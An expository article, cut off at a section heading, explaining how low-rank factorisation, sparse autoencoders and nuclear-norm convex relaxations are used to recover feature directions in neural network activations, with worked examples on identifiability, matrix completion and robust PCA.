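# Low-rank and convex relaxations for recovering structure in neural network representations

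## What does it mean to find structure in a network's representations?

A neural network processes an input, such as an image or a word in its context, in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes it on. Interpretability researchers try to use these vectors to work out what the network computes. One common approach is to write many activation vectors as combinations of a few shared directions, hoping that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a language, a sentiment or a grammatical role. This is a matrix factorisation problem. Most versions of it have many solutions, or a best solution that no known algorithm finds quickly, or both. A convex relaxation replaces such a problem with an easier one whose solution sometimes also solves the original.

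The tools for finding structure are older than the networks they are now applied to. Principal component analysis dates from 1901, and neuroscientists were fitting sparse dictionaries to natural images in 1996. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the use of principal components on a network's hidden states back to Jeffrey Elman's 1991 work on recurrent networks. The current interest began when *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and work at Anthropic applied sparse dictionaries to language models.

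### The activation matrix and its best low-rank approximation

Run a network on $N$ inputs and record the $d$ activations of one layer each time. Stacking the vectors side by side gives the activation matrix $X$, with $d$ rows and one column per input or token. The model is

$$X \approx WZ.$$

The matrix $W$ is the dictionary. It has $d$ rows, and each of its $m$ columns is an atom, a candidate feature direction. The matrix $Z$ is the code, and its entry $z_{ji}$ is how strongly atom $j$ is active on input $i$. So each activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of atoms, $x_i \approx \sum_j z_{ji} w_j$.

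The rank of $X$ is the smallest number of atoms that reproduces it exactly. Real activations are noisy and usually have full rank, so in practice we look for the rank-$k$ matrix closest to $X$. The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors any matrix as $X = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are orthogonal unit directions in activation space, and the columns of $V$ are orthogonal unit patterns across inputs. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$, which measure the strength of each direction. Keeping the $k$ largest singular values and zeroing the rest gives the closest rank-$k$ matrix in squared error (the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem).

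Udell, Horn and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Low Rank Models*, give the short version of the argument. Rotating a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries, so for any candidate $M$ of rank $k$,

$$\|X - M\|_F^2 = \|\Sigma - U^\top M V\|_F^2.$$

The task is now to approximate a diagonal matrix by one of rank $k$, and the best choice keeps the $k$ largest diagonal entries. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values.

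Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same computation, usually after subtracting the average activation from every column. Without that subtraction, its directions are the eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix $\frac{1}{N}XX^\top$, with eigenvalues $\sigma_j^2/N$. PCA is unusually easy to compute for a factorisation problem. Harold Hotelling did it by hand in 1933, in three rounds of iteration.

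### Why low rank does not name the features

A good low-rank approximation finds a subspace. It does not say which directions inside that subspace mean anything. Take any invertible $m \times m$ matrix $B$. Then

$$WZ = (WB)(B^{-1}Z),$$

so the dictionary $WB$ with the code $B^{-1}Z$ fits exactly as well as the original pair. There are infinitely many such matrices, and most of them blend every atom with every other. Training a network to do the factorisation does not help by itself. As Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, recount, a linear autoencoder with a squared-error loss recovers the principal subspace and leaves the dictionary free up to exactly this kind of transformation.

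The SVD returns definite directions because it requires them to be orthogonal. *Regularisation for PCA- and SVD-type matrix factorisations* (2021) explains that the decomposition is unique up to order and sign when the singular values all differ, but that this uniqueness disappears without the orthogonality requirement. Orthogonality is a convention of the method, however, and the directions a network uses need not be orthogonal.

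A two-dimensional example makes the problem concrete. Suppose a layer has two features, one along $(1, 0)$ and the other along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Each is active alone, equally often and at strength 1. The second-moment matrix is

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.68&0.24\\0.24&0.32\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, with eigenvectors along $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$. Neither direction is a feature, since $(2, 1)$ is proportional to the sum of the two features and $(1, -2)$ to their difference. Someone labelling these directions by hand would conclude that the layer encodes "something is present" and "this one rather than that one". Subtracting the mean first is worse, because the mean, $(0.8, 0.4)$, lies along $(2, 1)$ and only the difference direction remains.

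All of the following dictionaries, written with unit-length atoms, reconstruct the data perfectly:

| Dictionary | Code for $(1, 0)$ | Code for $(0.6, 0.8)$ | Sum of absolute code entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true features | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| The singular vectors | 0.894, 0.447 | 0.894, −0.447 | 2.683 |
| The coordinate axes | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 | 2.4 |

Reconstruction error does not distinguish them. Requiring the code to be nonnegative excludes the singular vectors but not the coordinate axes. The penalty in the last column does identify the true features. A weighted sum of unit vectors can be no longer than the sum of the absolute weights, so each activation of length 1 has a penalty of at least 1, with equality only if every active atom lies along the activation. This example favors the penalty because each feature appears on its own. Identifiability theory studies how closely real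 data must meet this condition for the penalty to recover the true features.

### Features as directions, and more of them than dimensions

The discussion so far has assumed that features are directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that this holds in real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a version in which each feature has a fixed direction, and the activation for an input is the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths. The map from features to activations has to be linear, but the features themselves can be complicated nonlinear functions of the input.

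Researchers have not settled how much of a network this describes. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts have such directions, from a strong one, in which all do. There is decent evidence for the weak version. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties off activations, and adding a direction to the activations often changes behaviour in the expected way. Barez and colleagues list a growing set of counterexamples to the strong version, including features that occupy several dimensions. Researchers also disagree about how to word the claim. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) contrasts a reading in which a feature only has to correspond to a one-dimensional direction with a stricter one in which adding and scaling activations must add and scale features. Map coordinates fit the stricter reading poorly, because doubling a city's coordinates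 gives a different place rather than more of the same city.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes writing a feature linearly, which it calls linear representation, from reading it linearly, which it calls linear accessibility. Accessibility requires a second vector for each feature, a linear probe $b_j$, whose inner product with the activation approximately equals the feature's strength. The probe must be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' atoms, but the atoms may overlap with each other. In the two-feature example, the probe $(1, -0.75)$ gives 1 on $(1, 0)$ and 0 on $(0.6, 0.8)$, so it reads the first feature exactly even though the atoms are only 53 degrees apart.

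That trick works for every feature at once only if there are no more features than dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more features than a layer has dimensions, along directions that are only nearly orthogonal. Each active feature then leaks into the readings of others, but the leakage stays small if few features are active at a time. Garg and colleagues showed that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active on any input, on the order of $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough for linear probes to read all of them to a fixed accuracy, and nearly that many are necessary. Classical results on compressed sensing show that a nonlinear decoder needs only on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided that $k$ stays small.

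Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They generated synthetic features, each zero with a set probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, and trained small models to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A linear model always kept the 5 most important features, much as PCA would. A model with a ReLU at the output (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) did the same when features were dense, meaning rarely zero. As the features became sparser, this model stored additional ones, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more elaborate geometric patterns.

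It is still a hypothesis that large language models use superposition, meaning that they represent more features than they have neurons. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. But Barez and colleagues point out that this can happen even when neurons outnumber features, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

If superposition does hold, low rank is the wrong constraint. A layer with $d$ dimensions gives an activation matrix of rank at most $d$, however many features produced it, and the SVD can never return more than $d$ directions. Worse, knowing the true dictionary is no longer enough to fix the code. Add a third feature along $(0, 1)$ to the example. The activation $(0.6, 0.8)$ could now come from the second feature alone, or from the first at strength 0.6 together with the third at 0.8. In fact a whole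 line of codes fits:

$$z = (0.6t,\; 1-t,\; 0.8t) \quad\text{for any } t.$$

Requiring the code to be nonnegative restricts the line to the segment between $t=0$ and $t=1$. Preferring the code with the fewest nonzero entries leaves only $t=0$, the second feature alone, so constraints on the code, not on the rank, determine the solution.

### Sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning fits $W$ and $Z$ together while keeping each column of $Z$ sparse. Classical algorithms solve a small optimisation problem for every activation vector, which is slow on the scale of a language model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains a one-layer network, the encoder, to guess the code directly. In its standard form, with the notation of Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, the encoder and decoder are

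$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = Wz + b,$$

and training minimises the average over inputs of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1, \qquad \text{with } \|w_j\|_2 = 1 \text{ for every atom.}$$

The ReLU makes the code nonnegative. The penalty uses $\|z\|_1$, the sum of the code's absolute entries, in place of the number of nonzero entries, because gradient descent gets no useful slope from that count. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the unit-length rule, training could lower the penalty by making atoms longer and code entries smaller, without making the code any sparser. The dictionary normally has several times as many atoms as the layer has dimensions.

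If the decoder bias $b$ is fixed at zero, the true atoms minimize this loss on the two-feature data for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 2, but the feature strengths come out too small, because the best code entry is $1 - \lambda/2$ instead of 1. This shrinkage is one reason many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest code entries for each input. If $b$ is free to vary, the true atoms no longer minimize the loss. Setting $b = (1, 0)$ and using a single atom along the difference between the two features, $(-0.4, 0.8)$ scaled to unit length, gives less than half the loss of the true atoms with $b = 0$.

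A sparse autoencoder's loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity but doesn't measure whether the learned features match the network's own. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats recovery of the underlying features as a separate outcome that needs its own evidence.

### Unique, computable, used

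Whether a factorisation of activations is unique, whether anyone can compute it, and whether the network uses it are three separate questions. A yes to one implies very little about the others, and many disagreements about these methods come from confusing these questions.

Uniqueness is called identifiability here. A factorisation is identifiable if data generated from some $W$ and $Z$ determine those factors up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling the atoms. The matrix $B$ above is the basic obstacle to identifiability, and only extra conditions on the factors remove it.

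A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. A convex problem minimises a convex function over a convex set. This helps with computation because any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Factorisation in terms of $W$ and $Z$ is not convex, and *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) illustrates why by swapping two neurons. In the two-feature example, swapping the order of the atoms, and of the codes to match, gives a second solution that also fits perfectly. Averaging the two solutions turns both atoms into $(0.8, 0.4)$ and every code entry into 0.5, so the model predicts $(0.8, 0.4)$ for every input, which is wrong each time.

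A convex relaxation replaces a non-convex minimization problem with a convex one by enlarging the set of allowed solutions or lowering the objective. Its optimal value therefore cannot exceed that of the original problem. If its solution is also allowed in the original problem and has the same objective value there, it solves that problem too. The best-known example replaces a matrix's rank with its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

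A problem is tractable, roughly, if some algorithm solves it in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Nonnegative matrix factorisation and sparse dictionary learning are both NP-hard in general, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of either. Convex problems are usually tractable, but not always. Dorrell shows that dictionary learning becomes convex when the dictionary is extremely wide, yet checking whether a candidate solution satisfies the constraints is still NP-hard.

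PCA is easy to compute, but its components are arbitrary as a set of features. Features can also be unique but hard to compute. Wang and colleagues built synthetic data from 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, with 5 active at a time, and they expect the true dictionary to be unique in this setting. When they matched each atom from an ordinary SAE to its best true counterpart, the average cosine similarity was only 0.48.

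Even a unique factorisation may describe the activations rather than the network. Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying a model's word embeddings by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that act on them by $M^{-1}$, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The principal directions, however, generally change. If $M$ sends the two example features to $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the second-moment matrix becomes a multiple of the identity, so PCA has no preferred directions.

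Variance is also a poor guide to importance because a simple feature can account for much more of it than a complex one that the network also computes correctly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. It reported both correctly on new data, and its last layer read both out in the same way. But the linear property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output and the nonlinear one for about 5%, so the leading principal components showed clusters for the linear property and almost no trace of the other. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first reported these biases, extends the warning to autoencoders, since a squared-error loss also favours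 whatever varies most.

Showing that a network uses a feature requires intervening on the network, for instance by deleting the feature and checking whether the matching behaviour disappears. This evidence can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from 2024 in which editing activations along a direction changed a model's answer as intended, but did so by activating a dormant pathway that the model had not been using before the edit.

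## Why replace rank with the nuclear norm, and when does that work?

A single SVD finds the rank-$k$ matrix closest to a fully recorded activation matrix. The problem becomes hard when the data fix the matrix only partly, because some entries are missing or because someone kept a few weighted sums of the entries instead of the entries themselves. Many matrices then fit, and the natural choice is one with the lowest rank:

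$$\min_M\ \mathrm{rank}(M)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{A}(M)=b.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is a linear map that turns a matrix into $p$ measurements, and $b$ contains their observed values.

Finding the lowest-rank matrix $M$ that satisfies a set of linear equations is NP-hard. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2008) shows why with a special case. If $M$ has to be diagonal, its rank is the number of nonzero diagonal entries, so the task is to find the sparsest vector that satisfies a set of linear equations, which is already NP-hard. The exact algorithms known in 2008 took time that grew doubly exponentially with the size of the matrix.

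The diagonal case also suggests a substitute for rank. Rank counts the nonzero singular values, so the counterpart of the sparse autoencoder's penalty is their sum, the nuclear norm $\|M\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i$. Fazel, Hindi and Boyd (2001), in *A Rank Minimization Heuristic with Application to Minimum Order System Approximation*, arrived at it from control engineering, where people were already minimising the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues. The trace of such a matrix equals its nuclear norm.

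### The convex envelope of rank

The nuclear norm depends on a matrix's scale but rank doesn't, so comparing them requires a limit on the matrix's singular values. One such limit is the unit ball of the spectral norm, which is the set of matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1. On this ball the nuclear norm never exceeds the rank, because the nuclear norm of a rank-$r$ matrix is the sum of its $r$ nonzero singular values, each at most 1. Maryam Fazel's thesis, *Matrix Rank Minimization with Applications*, gives the stronger result that the nuclear norm is the convex envelope of rank on the ball, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds rank there.

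A short argument proves this. Take a matrix $M$ in the ball and build a random matrix from its singular directions, including direction $i$ at strength 1 with probability $\sigma_i$ and dropping it otherwise. The average of this random matrix is $M$, and its average rank is $\sum_i\sigma_i=\|M\|_*$. If the singular values are 0.7 and 0.2, for instance, the average rank is 0.9. Now let $g$ be any convex function that never exceeds the rank on the ball. The value of a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values, so

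$$g(M)\ \le\ \text{average of } g\ \le\ \text{average rank}\ =\ \|M\|_*.$$

The limit on size is essential because without it, the largest convex function below rank would be zero everywhere, which is useless as a substitute for rank. Rank is bounded over all matrices of a given shape, so any convex function below it is bounded above and must therefore be constant. That constant can be at most 0 because the zero matrix has rank 0.

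The envelope also gives a lower bound on the minimum rank. If the lowest-rank solution has spectral norm $s$, its rank is at least the minimum nuclear norm divided by $s$. Recht and colleagues point out that using this bound requires knowing $s$, or at least an upper limit on it.

Grussler and Giselsson (2016), in *Low-Rank Inducing Norms with Optimality Interpretations*, found that the nuclear norm is also the convex envelope of the spectral norm restricted to matrices of rank at most 1. In that sense, it is the right relaxation for a target rank of 1, whatever rank the user wants. They defined a family of norms that does the same for any target rank $r$. If a solution to the relaxed problem has rank at most $r$, which can be checked after solving, it also solves the corresponding rank-constrained problem.

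### The nuclear norm as a cost on dictionary and code

The nuclear norm also has a form in terms of the factors. With at least as many atoms as the rank of $X$,

$$\|X\|_*=\min_{X=WZ}\ \tfrac12\left(\|W\|_F^2+\|Z\|_F^2\right),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. To see that the right-hand side can be as small as the left, split the SVD evenly by setting $W=U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $Z=\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top$. Each factor then has squared size $\sum_i\sigma_i$, and half their sum is $\|X\|_*$.

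It cannot be smaller. Write $X$ as a sum of rank-one terms $w_j z_j^\top$, where $w_j$ is an atom and $z_j^\top$ is the matching row of the code. A rank-one matrix has a single nonzero singular value, $\|w_j\|\|z_j\|$. The triangle inequality, followed by the fact that $ab\le\frac12(a^2+b^2)$, gives

$$\|X\|_*\ \le\ \sum_j\|w_j\|\,\|z_j\|\ \le\ \tfrac12\sum_j\left(\|w_j\|^2+\|z_j\|^2\right).$$

The middle expression assigns a penalty to each way of writing $X$ as a sum of rank-one terms, with no limit on the number of terms. The nuclear norm is the smallest such penalty, which makes it the simplest example of a decomposition norm.

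This penalty does not identify features. Take the two features $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ from the earlier example, with one input for each. The penalty is $1+1=2$ for the true features, 1.966 for the coordinate axes, and 1.897, the nuclear norm, for the singular vectors. The sum of absolute code entries ranked these three dictionaries in the opposite order. The minimizer is also not unique, because for any orthogonal matrix $Q$, the factors $WQ$ and $Q^\top Z$ have the same squared sizes as $W$ and $Z$. So the nuclear norm narrows the choice from all invertible matrices to orthogonal ones, and the remaining factorizations need not include the true features.

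The factored form helps with computation because it replaces the $dN$ unknowns of a $d\times N$ matrix with $r(d+N)$. Recht and colleagues reported that a desktop computer could then handle matrices whose two dimensions added up to hundreds of thousands, while general-purpose convex solvers struggled when the dimensions were much above 100. However, the factored problem is not convex, so a local search may stop at a poor solution. The same penalty on the factors appears as weight decay in network training.

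### On complete data, only a shrunken SVD

Suppose every entry of $X$ is available and the loss is squared error. The nuclear-norm problem is

$$\min_M\ \tfrac12\|X-M\|_F^2+\tau\|M\|_*,$$

where $\tau$ sets the weight of the penalty. Fix the singular values of $M$ for a moment. The error is then smallest when $M$ has the same singular vectors as $X$, so the problem splits into one small problem per singular value: choose $s\ge0$ to minimise $\frac12(\sigma-s)^2+\tau s$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $s=\sigma-\tau$, or $s=0$ if that is negative. Cai, Candès and Shen (2008), in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion*, built their method on this operation, known as singular-value soft-thresholding. With singular values 5, 2 and 0.5 and a threshold of $\tau=1$, the result has singular values 4, 1 and 0.

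The singular vectors don't change. Ordinary truncation to rank 2 would keep the values 5 and 2, with a squared error of 0.25 instead of 2.25. Applying the nuclear norm to a complete activation matrix with squared loss therefore gives the same directions as PCA without centring, but with smaller singular values, and $\tau$ determines the rank indirectly.

So the relaxation is useful only when the problem is not plain approximation, because entries are missing or corrupted, the measurements are indirect, or the data include labels. Even then, soft-thresholding is the main computational step. For missing entries, *Matrix Completion Survey* (2025) describes a loop that thresholds the current matrix, compares the result with the known entries, adds a multiple of the mismatch back in, and repeats until the relative error falls below $10^{-4}$. Strictly, this loop minimises the nuclear norm plus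 a squared-size term that is negligible only when $\tau$ is large.

*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) considers training many linear classifiers on shared data. Linear probes on a network's activations fit this setup. The classifiers' weight vectors form the columns of a matrix, and each label constrains the inner product of an example with one column. If the classifiers rely on a few common directions, the matrix has low rank, and minimising its nuclear norm lets the labels for one classifier help estimate the others.

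### Two completions, one right and one wrong

For a $2\times2$ matrix, $(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)^2=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\sigma_1\sigma_2$, so

$$\|M\|_*=\sqrt{\|M\|_F^2+2\,|\det M|}.$$

That makes it easy to complete a matrix with one missing entry by hand. Start with

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&x\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|M\|_*^2=6+x^2+2\,|2x-1|.$$

The right-hand side equals $x^2-4x+8$ below $x=0.5$, where it falls as $x$ increases, and $(x+2)^2$ above $x=0.5$, where it rises. Its minimum is at $x=0.5$, where the determinant is zero and the rank is 1, so the relaxation finds the lowest-rank solution in this example.

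Now change the known entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&x\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|M\|_*^2=9+x^2+2\,|x-4|.$$

The matrix has rank one at $x=4$, where its nuclear norm is 5. For $x<4$, the squared nuclear norm is $(x-1)^2+16$, which is smallest at $x=1$. There the singular values are 3 and 1, so the nuclear norm is 4 and the rank is 2. Minimizing the nuclear norm therefore returns the wrong matrix, even though the data contain no noise and only one rank-one answer exists.

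The same calculation with known entries $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $a\neq0$ is diagonally opposite the gap, gives a general rule. The rank-one answer is $x=bc/a$, and the relaxation finds it if and only if this entry is no larger in magnitude than the one diagonally opposite, $|bc/a|\le|a|$. This condition arises because the nuclear norm depends on the matrix's size as well as its rank, so minimizing it penalizes a large missing entry.

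In larger matrices, the nuclear norm can fail even when most of the missing entries are small. Grussler and Giselsson built two $10\times10$ matrices of rank 5 and hid every entry that was not positive. In the first, 22 entries were missing, most of them small, and the nuclear norm returned a matrix of full rank. In the second, 33 entries were missing, of about the same size as the known ones, and the nuclear norm failed again. Norms from their family with target rank 5 recovered both matrices exactly, but each matrix needed a different norm. The examples are small and the missing entries are far from random, so the standard guarantees do not cover them.

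### When success is certain

Those guarantees come in several forms, and some of them concern the measurements more than the matrix. The restricted isometry property requires the measurements to roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Recht and colleagues define $\delta_r$ as the smallest number for which

$$(1-\delta_r)\|M\|_F\ \le\ \|\mathcal{A}(M)\|\ \le\ (1+\delta_r)\|M\|_F$$

for all $M$ of rank at most $r$. If $\delta_{2r}<1$, at most one matrix of rank $r$ fits the data: the difference between two such matrices would have rank at most $2r$ and produce only zero measurements, which the left-hand inequality forbids. If $\delta_{5r}<1/10$, minimising the nuclear norm finds that matrix. The first condition is about uniqueness and the second, which is stricter, about computation.

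Random measurements satisfy both conditions with high probability once there are on the order of $r(d+N)\log(dN)$ of them. This is close to the minimum needed, since a $d\times N$ matrix of rank $r$ has $r(d+N-r)$ degrees of freedom. In a test on a $46\times81$ image of the MIT logo, which has rank 5, recovery became perfect at around 1,200 random measurements, about twice the degrees of freedom and a third of the 3,726 entries.

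Missing-entry problems never have this property. If a matrix's only nonzero entry is hidden, the matrix has rank 1 but all its observed entries are zero, so $\delta_1$ is at least 1. Checking whether a given set of measurements has the property is at least as hard as solving the rank problem itself. A researcher can ensure the property holds by choosing to store random combinations of activations, but can't verify it for measurements that someone else chose.

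Recht, Xu and Hassibi (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Success of the Nuclear Norm Heuristic*, replaced this sufficient condition with a necessary and sufficient one, for ranks below half the smaller dimension. It concerns the null space of $\mathcal{A}$, the matrices $Y$ with $\mathcal{A}(Y)=0$, which can be added to a matrix without changing the observed values. The condition requires that $\|Y_1\|_*<\|Y_2\|_*$ whenever such a $Y$ is split into a part $Y_1$ of rank $r$ and a part $Y_2$ of higher rank. If it holds, the relaxation recovers every matrix of rank $r$; otherwise, the relaxation fails for some set of observed values.

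A related test applies to a single matrix. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the projections onto its column and row spaces. The matrix has minimal nuclear norm if every undetectable change satisfies

$$\|(I-P)Y(I-Q)\|_*\ \ge\ \|PYQ\|_*.$$

In the two completions above, the undetectable changes are multiples of the matrix with a 1 in the bottom-right corner and zeros elsewhere. For the first completion, the two sides of the test are 0.8 and 0.2, so the rank-one answer passes. For the second, they are 0.2 and 0.8, so it fails. In general, passing the test is sufficient for recovery but not necessary, although the relaxation does not recover a rank-one matrix that fails.

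The same paper gives an explicit formula for how many Gaussian measurements are enough. When $n$ is large, about $0.51n^2$ measurements are enough to recover a given $n\times n$ matrix of rank $n/10$, which has about $0.19n^2$ degrees of freedom. For very low ranks, the formula gives more measurements than needed, since it never falls below about $0.28n^2$.

### Spread-out matrices and scattered errors

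For missing entries the matrix itself has to cooperate. Candès and Recht give the example of a matrix with a single 1 in a corner and zeros elsewhere. Someone who sees a random 90% of its entries will see nothing but zeros one time in ten, and no method can help. Recovery therefore requires singular vectors that are spread over many coordinates. For an $r$-dimensional subspace of an $n$-dimensional space, with projection $P$, they measure this by the coherence

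$$\mu=\frac{n}{r}\,\max_i\|Pe_i\|^2,$$

where $e_i$ is the $i$-th coordinate direction. Coherence is 1 when the subspace treats all coordinates alike and $n/r$ when it contains one of them.

Their theorem assumes that the column and row spaces both have low coherence, that the matrix $\sum_k u_kv_k^\top$ built from the singular vectors has no large entry, and that the observed positions are chosen uniformly at random. If the rank $r$ is small enough, on the order of $n^{1.2}\,r\log n$ observed entries are enough for the nuclear-norm minimiser to be unique and equal to the true matrix with high probability, where $n$ is the larger dimension.

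Coherence is the only quantity in this theory that could be measured directly on activations, using an SVD of a fully recorded sample. Sparse features give reason to expect high coherence on the input side. Suppose a feature is active on only 10 of 10,000 inputs, equally strongly on each, and the activation matrix has rank 100 and is built from 100 linearly independent atoms. The row space then contains a pattern concentrated on 10 coordinates, so its coherence is at least $10{,}000/(100\times10)=10$, compared with a minimum of 1. This bound rises as the feature becomes rarer. Sparse codes therefore make missing entries harder to fill in, although they make features easier to identify. A direction that nearly coincides with a single neuron has the same effect on the neuron side.

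Measuring the matrix's coherence would still not guarantee that a particular completion is correct, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified. A more useful test is to hide some known activations, complete the matrix, and compare the completed entries with the hidden values. Anyone who can run the network can do this, and can choose the hidden positions at random, as the theorem requires. The result for classifiers is harder to apply because it covers examples that form an orthonormal basis, which the activations of real inputs normally don't.

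Corrupted entries are worse than missing ones because nobody knows where they are. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, model the data as $X=L+S$, with $L$ of low rank and $S$ sparse but possibly enormous. One large error can ruin ordinary PCA. Minimising the rank of $L$ plus a multiple of the number of nonzero entries in $S$ is NP-hard, as *Efficient Algorithms for Robust and Stable Principal Component Pursuit Problems* (2013) notes, so the relaxation replaces both terms:

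$$\min_{L,S}\ \|L\|_*+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|S_{ij}|\quad\text{subject to}\quad L+S=X.$$

Candès and colleagues proved that $\lambda=1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the larger dimension, works without tuning. For 10,000 inputs to a layer with fewer than 10,000 neurons, $\lambda$ is 0.01. The split is exact with high probability if $L$ is incoherent, its rank is at most a constant times $n'/(\mu\log^2 n)$, where $n'$ is the smaller dimension, and the errors, which can be any size, occupy at most a fixed fraction of the entries in uniformly random positions. In surveillance video, where each column is a frame, $L$ is the still background and $S$ is the people moving through it. A variant that requires $L+S$ to match the data only approximately also allows small noise in every entry.

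The assumption that errors fall at random positions may not hold for activations. If the unusual values all belong to a few neurons or a few tokens, they fill whole rows or columns of the matrix. This pattern is itself low-rank, so the data may not determine whether it belongs to $L$ or $S$. Researchers can't check the assumption beforehand because $L$ and $S$ are unknown. After solving the problem, they can check whether the estimated errors are scattered and whether the estimated $L$ is incoherent. This is a reasonable check, though a wrong split could pass it.

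### A recipe for other kinds of structure

The sum of absolute values and the nuclear norm are two results of one construction. Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues (2010), in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems*, begin with a set $\mathcal{S}$ of simple building blocks and define the atomic norm of $x$ as the lowest total weight needed to assemble it:

$$\|x\|_{\mathcal{S}}=\inf\Big\{\sum_a c_a\ :\ x=\sum_a c_a\,a,\ \ c_a\ge0,\ a\in\mathcal{S}\Big\}.$$

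If the building blocks are the coordinate vectors and their negatives, this is the sum of absolute values. If they are the rank-one matrices of unit size, it is the nuclear norm. Rank-one matrices together with suitably scaled single-entry matrices give the robust PCA objective. (These building blocks can be whole matrices, unlike the atoms of a dictionary, which are single directions.)

Deriving the nuclear norm as an atomic norm avoids an arbitrary choice in the convex-envelope argument. The envelope depends on the ball used to limit the size of the matrix, and the Euclidean ball would have given a different function, whereas the atomic norm depends only on the building blocks. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also argue that the atomic norm is the best convex penalty that treats all building blocks equally. Any such penalty cannot increase when moving from one block toward another, and the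 atomic norm has as few other non-increasing directions as possible.

Recovery depends on the directions in which a small step from the true $x$ does not increase the norm. These directions form a cone. The relaxation returns $x$ as its unique answer exactly when the cone contains no nonzero change that the measurements fail to detect. The undetectable changes form the null space of the measurement map, which is less likely to intersect a narrow cone, so a narrow cone requires fewer measurements. For an $n\times n$ matrix of rank $r$, this geometry shows that $3r(2n-r)$ Gaussian measurements are enough. That is three times the matrix's degrees of freedom and, at low rank, a large improvement on the earlier bound.

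An atomic norm can be convex and still be intractable to compute. The analogue of the nuclear norm for three-dimensional arrays of numbers, for example, is intractable in general. A looser norm may be easier to compute, but it widens the cone and so raises the number of measurements. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compare three norms for $n\times n$ matrices of the form $zz^\top$, where every entry of $z$ is 1 or $-1$. The exact norm needs on the order of $n$ measurements, but there is no known efficient way to compute it. A relaxation that requires a unit diagonal and no negative eigenvalues is tractable and still needs only on the order of $n$. A much cruder one, which requires only a unit diagonal and entries between $-1$ and 1, needs $(n^2-n)/4$. For $n=100$, that is 2,475 measurements to find 4,950 unknown signs. The middle option shows that a relaxation can be tractable with almost no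 extra measurements, provided that it keeps the sharp corners at the solutions that matter.

The recipe can also be adapted when the singular vectors are the wrong answer. The nuclear norm allows any pair of unit vectors as a building block, and the total weight is smallest when vectors from different pairs are orthogonal. If we expect nonnegative or sparse codes, we can allow only rank-one matrices $wz^\top$ whose row $z^\top$ has that property, or penalise the others more heavily. The resulting norm is still convex, but it may be as hard to compute as the original factorisation.

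## Can learning a sparse dictionary be made convex?

Sparse dictionary learning becomes convex if the number of atoms is unlimited. Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008) showed this in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* by optimising over the product $WZ$ of the dictionary and the code, as nuclear-norm methods do, instead of over each factor separately. But under the usual sparsity penalty, the best dictionary of unlimited size is a copy of the data, and the penalties that avoid this are hard to compute.

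### From a penalty on the factors to a norm

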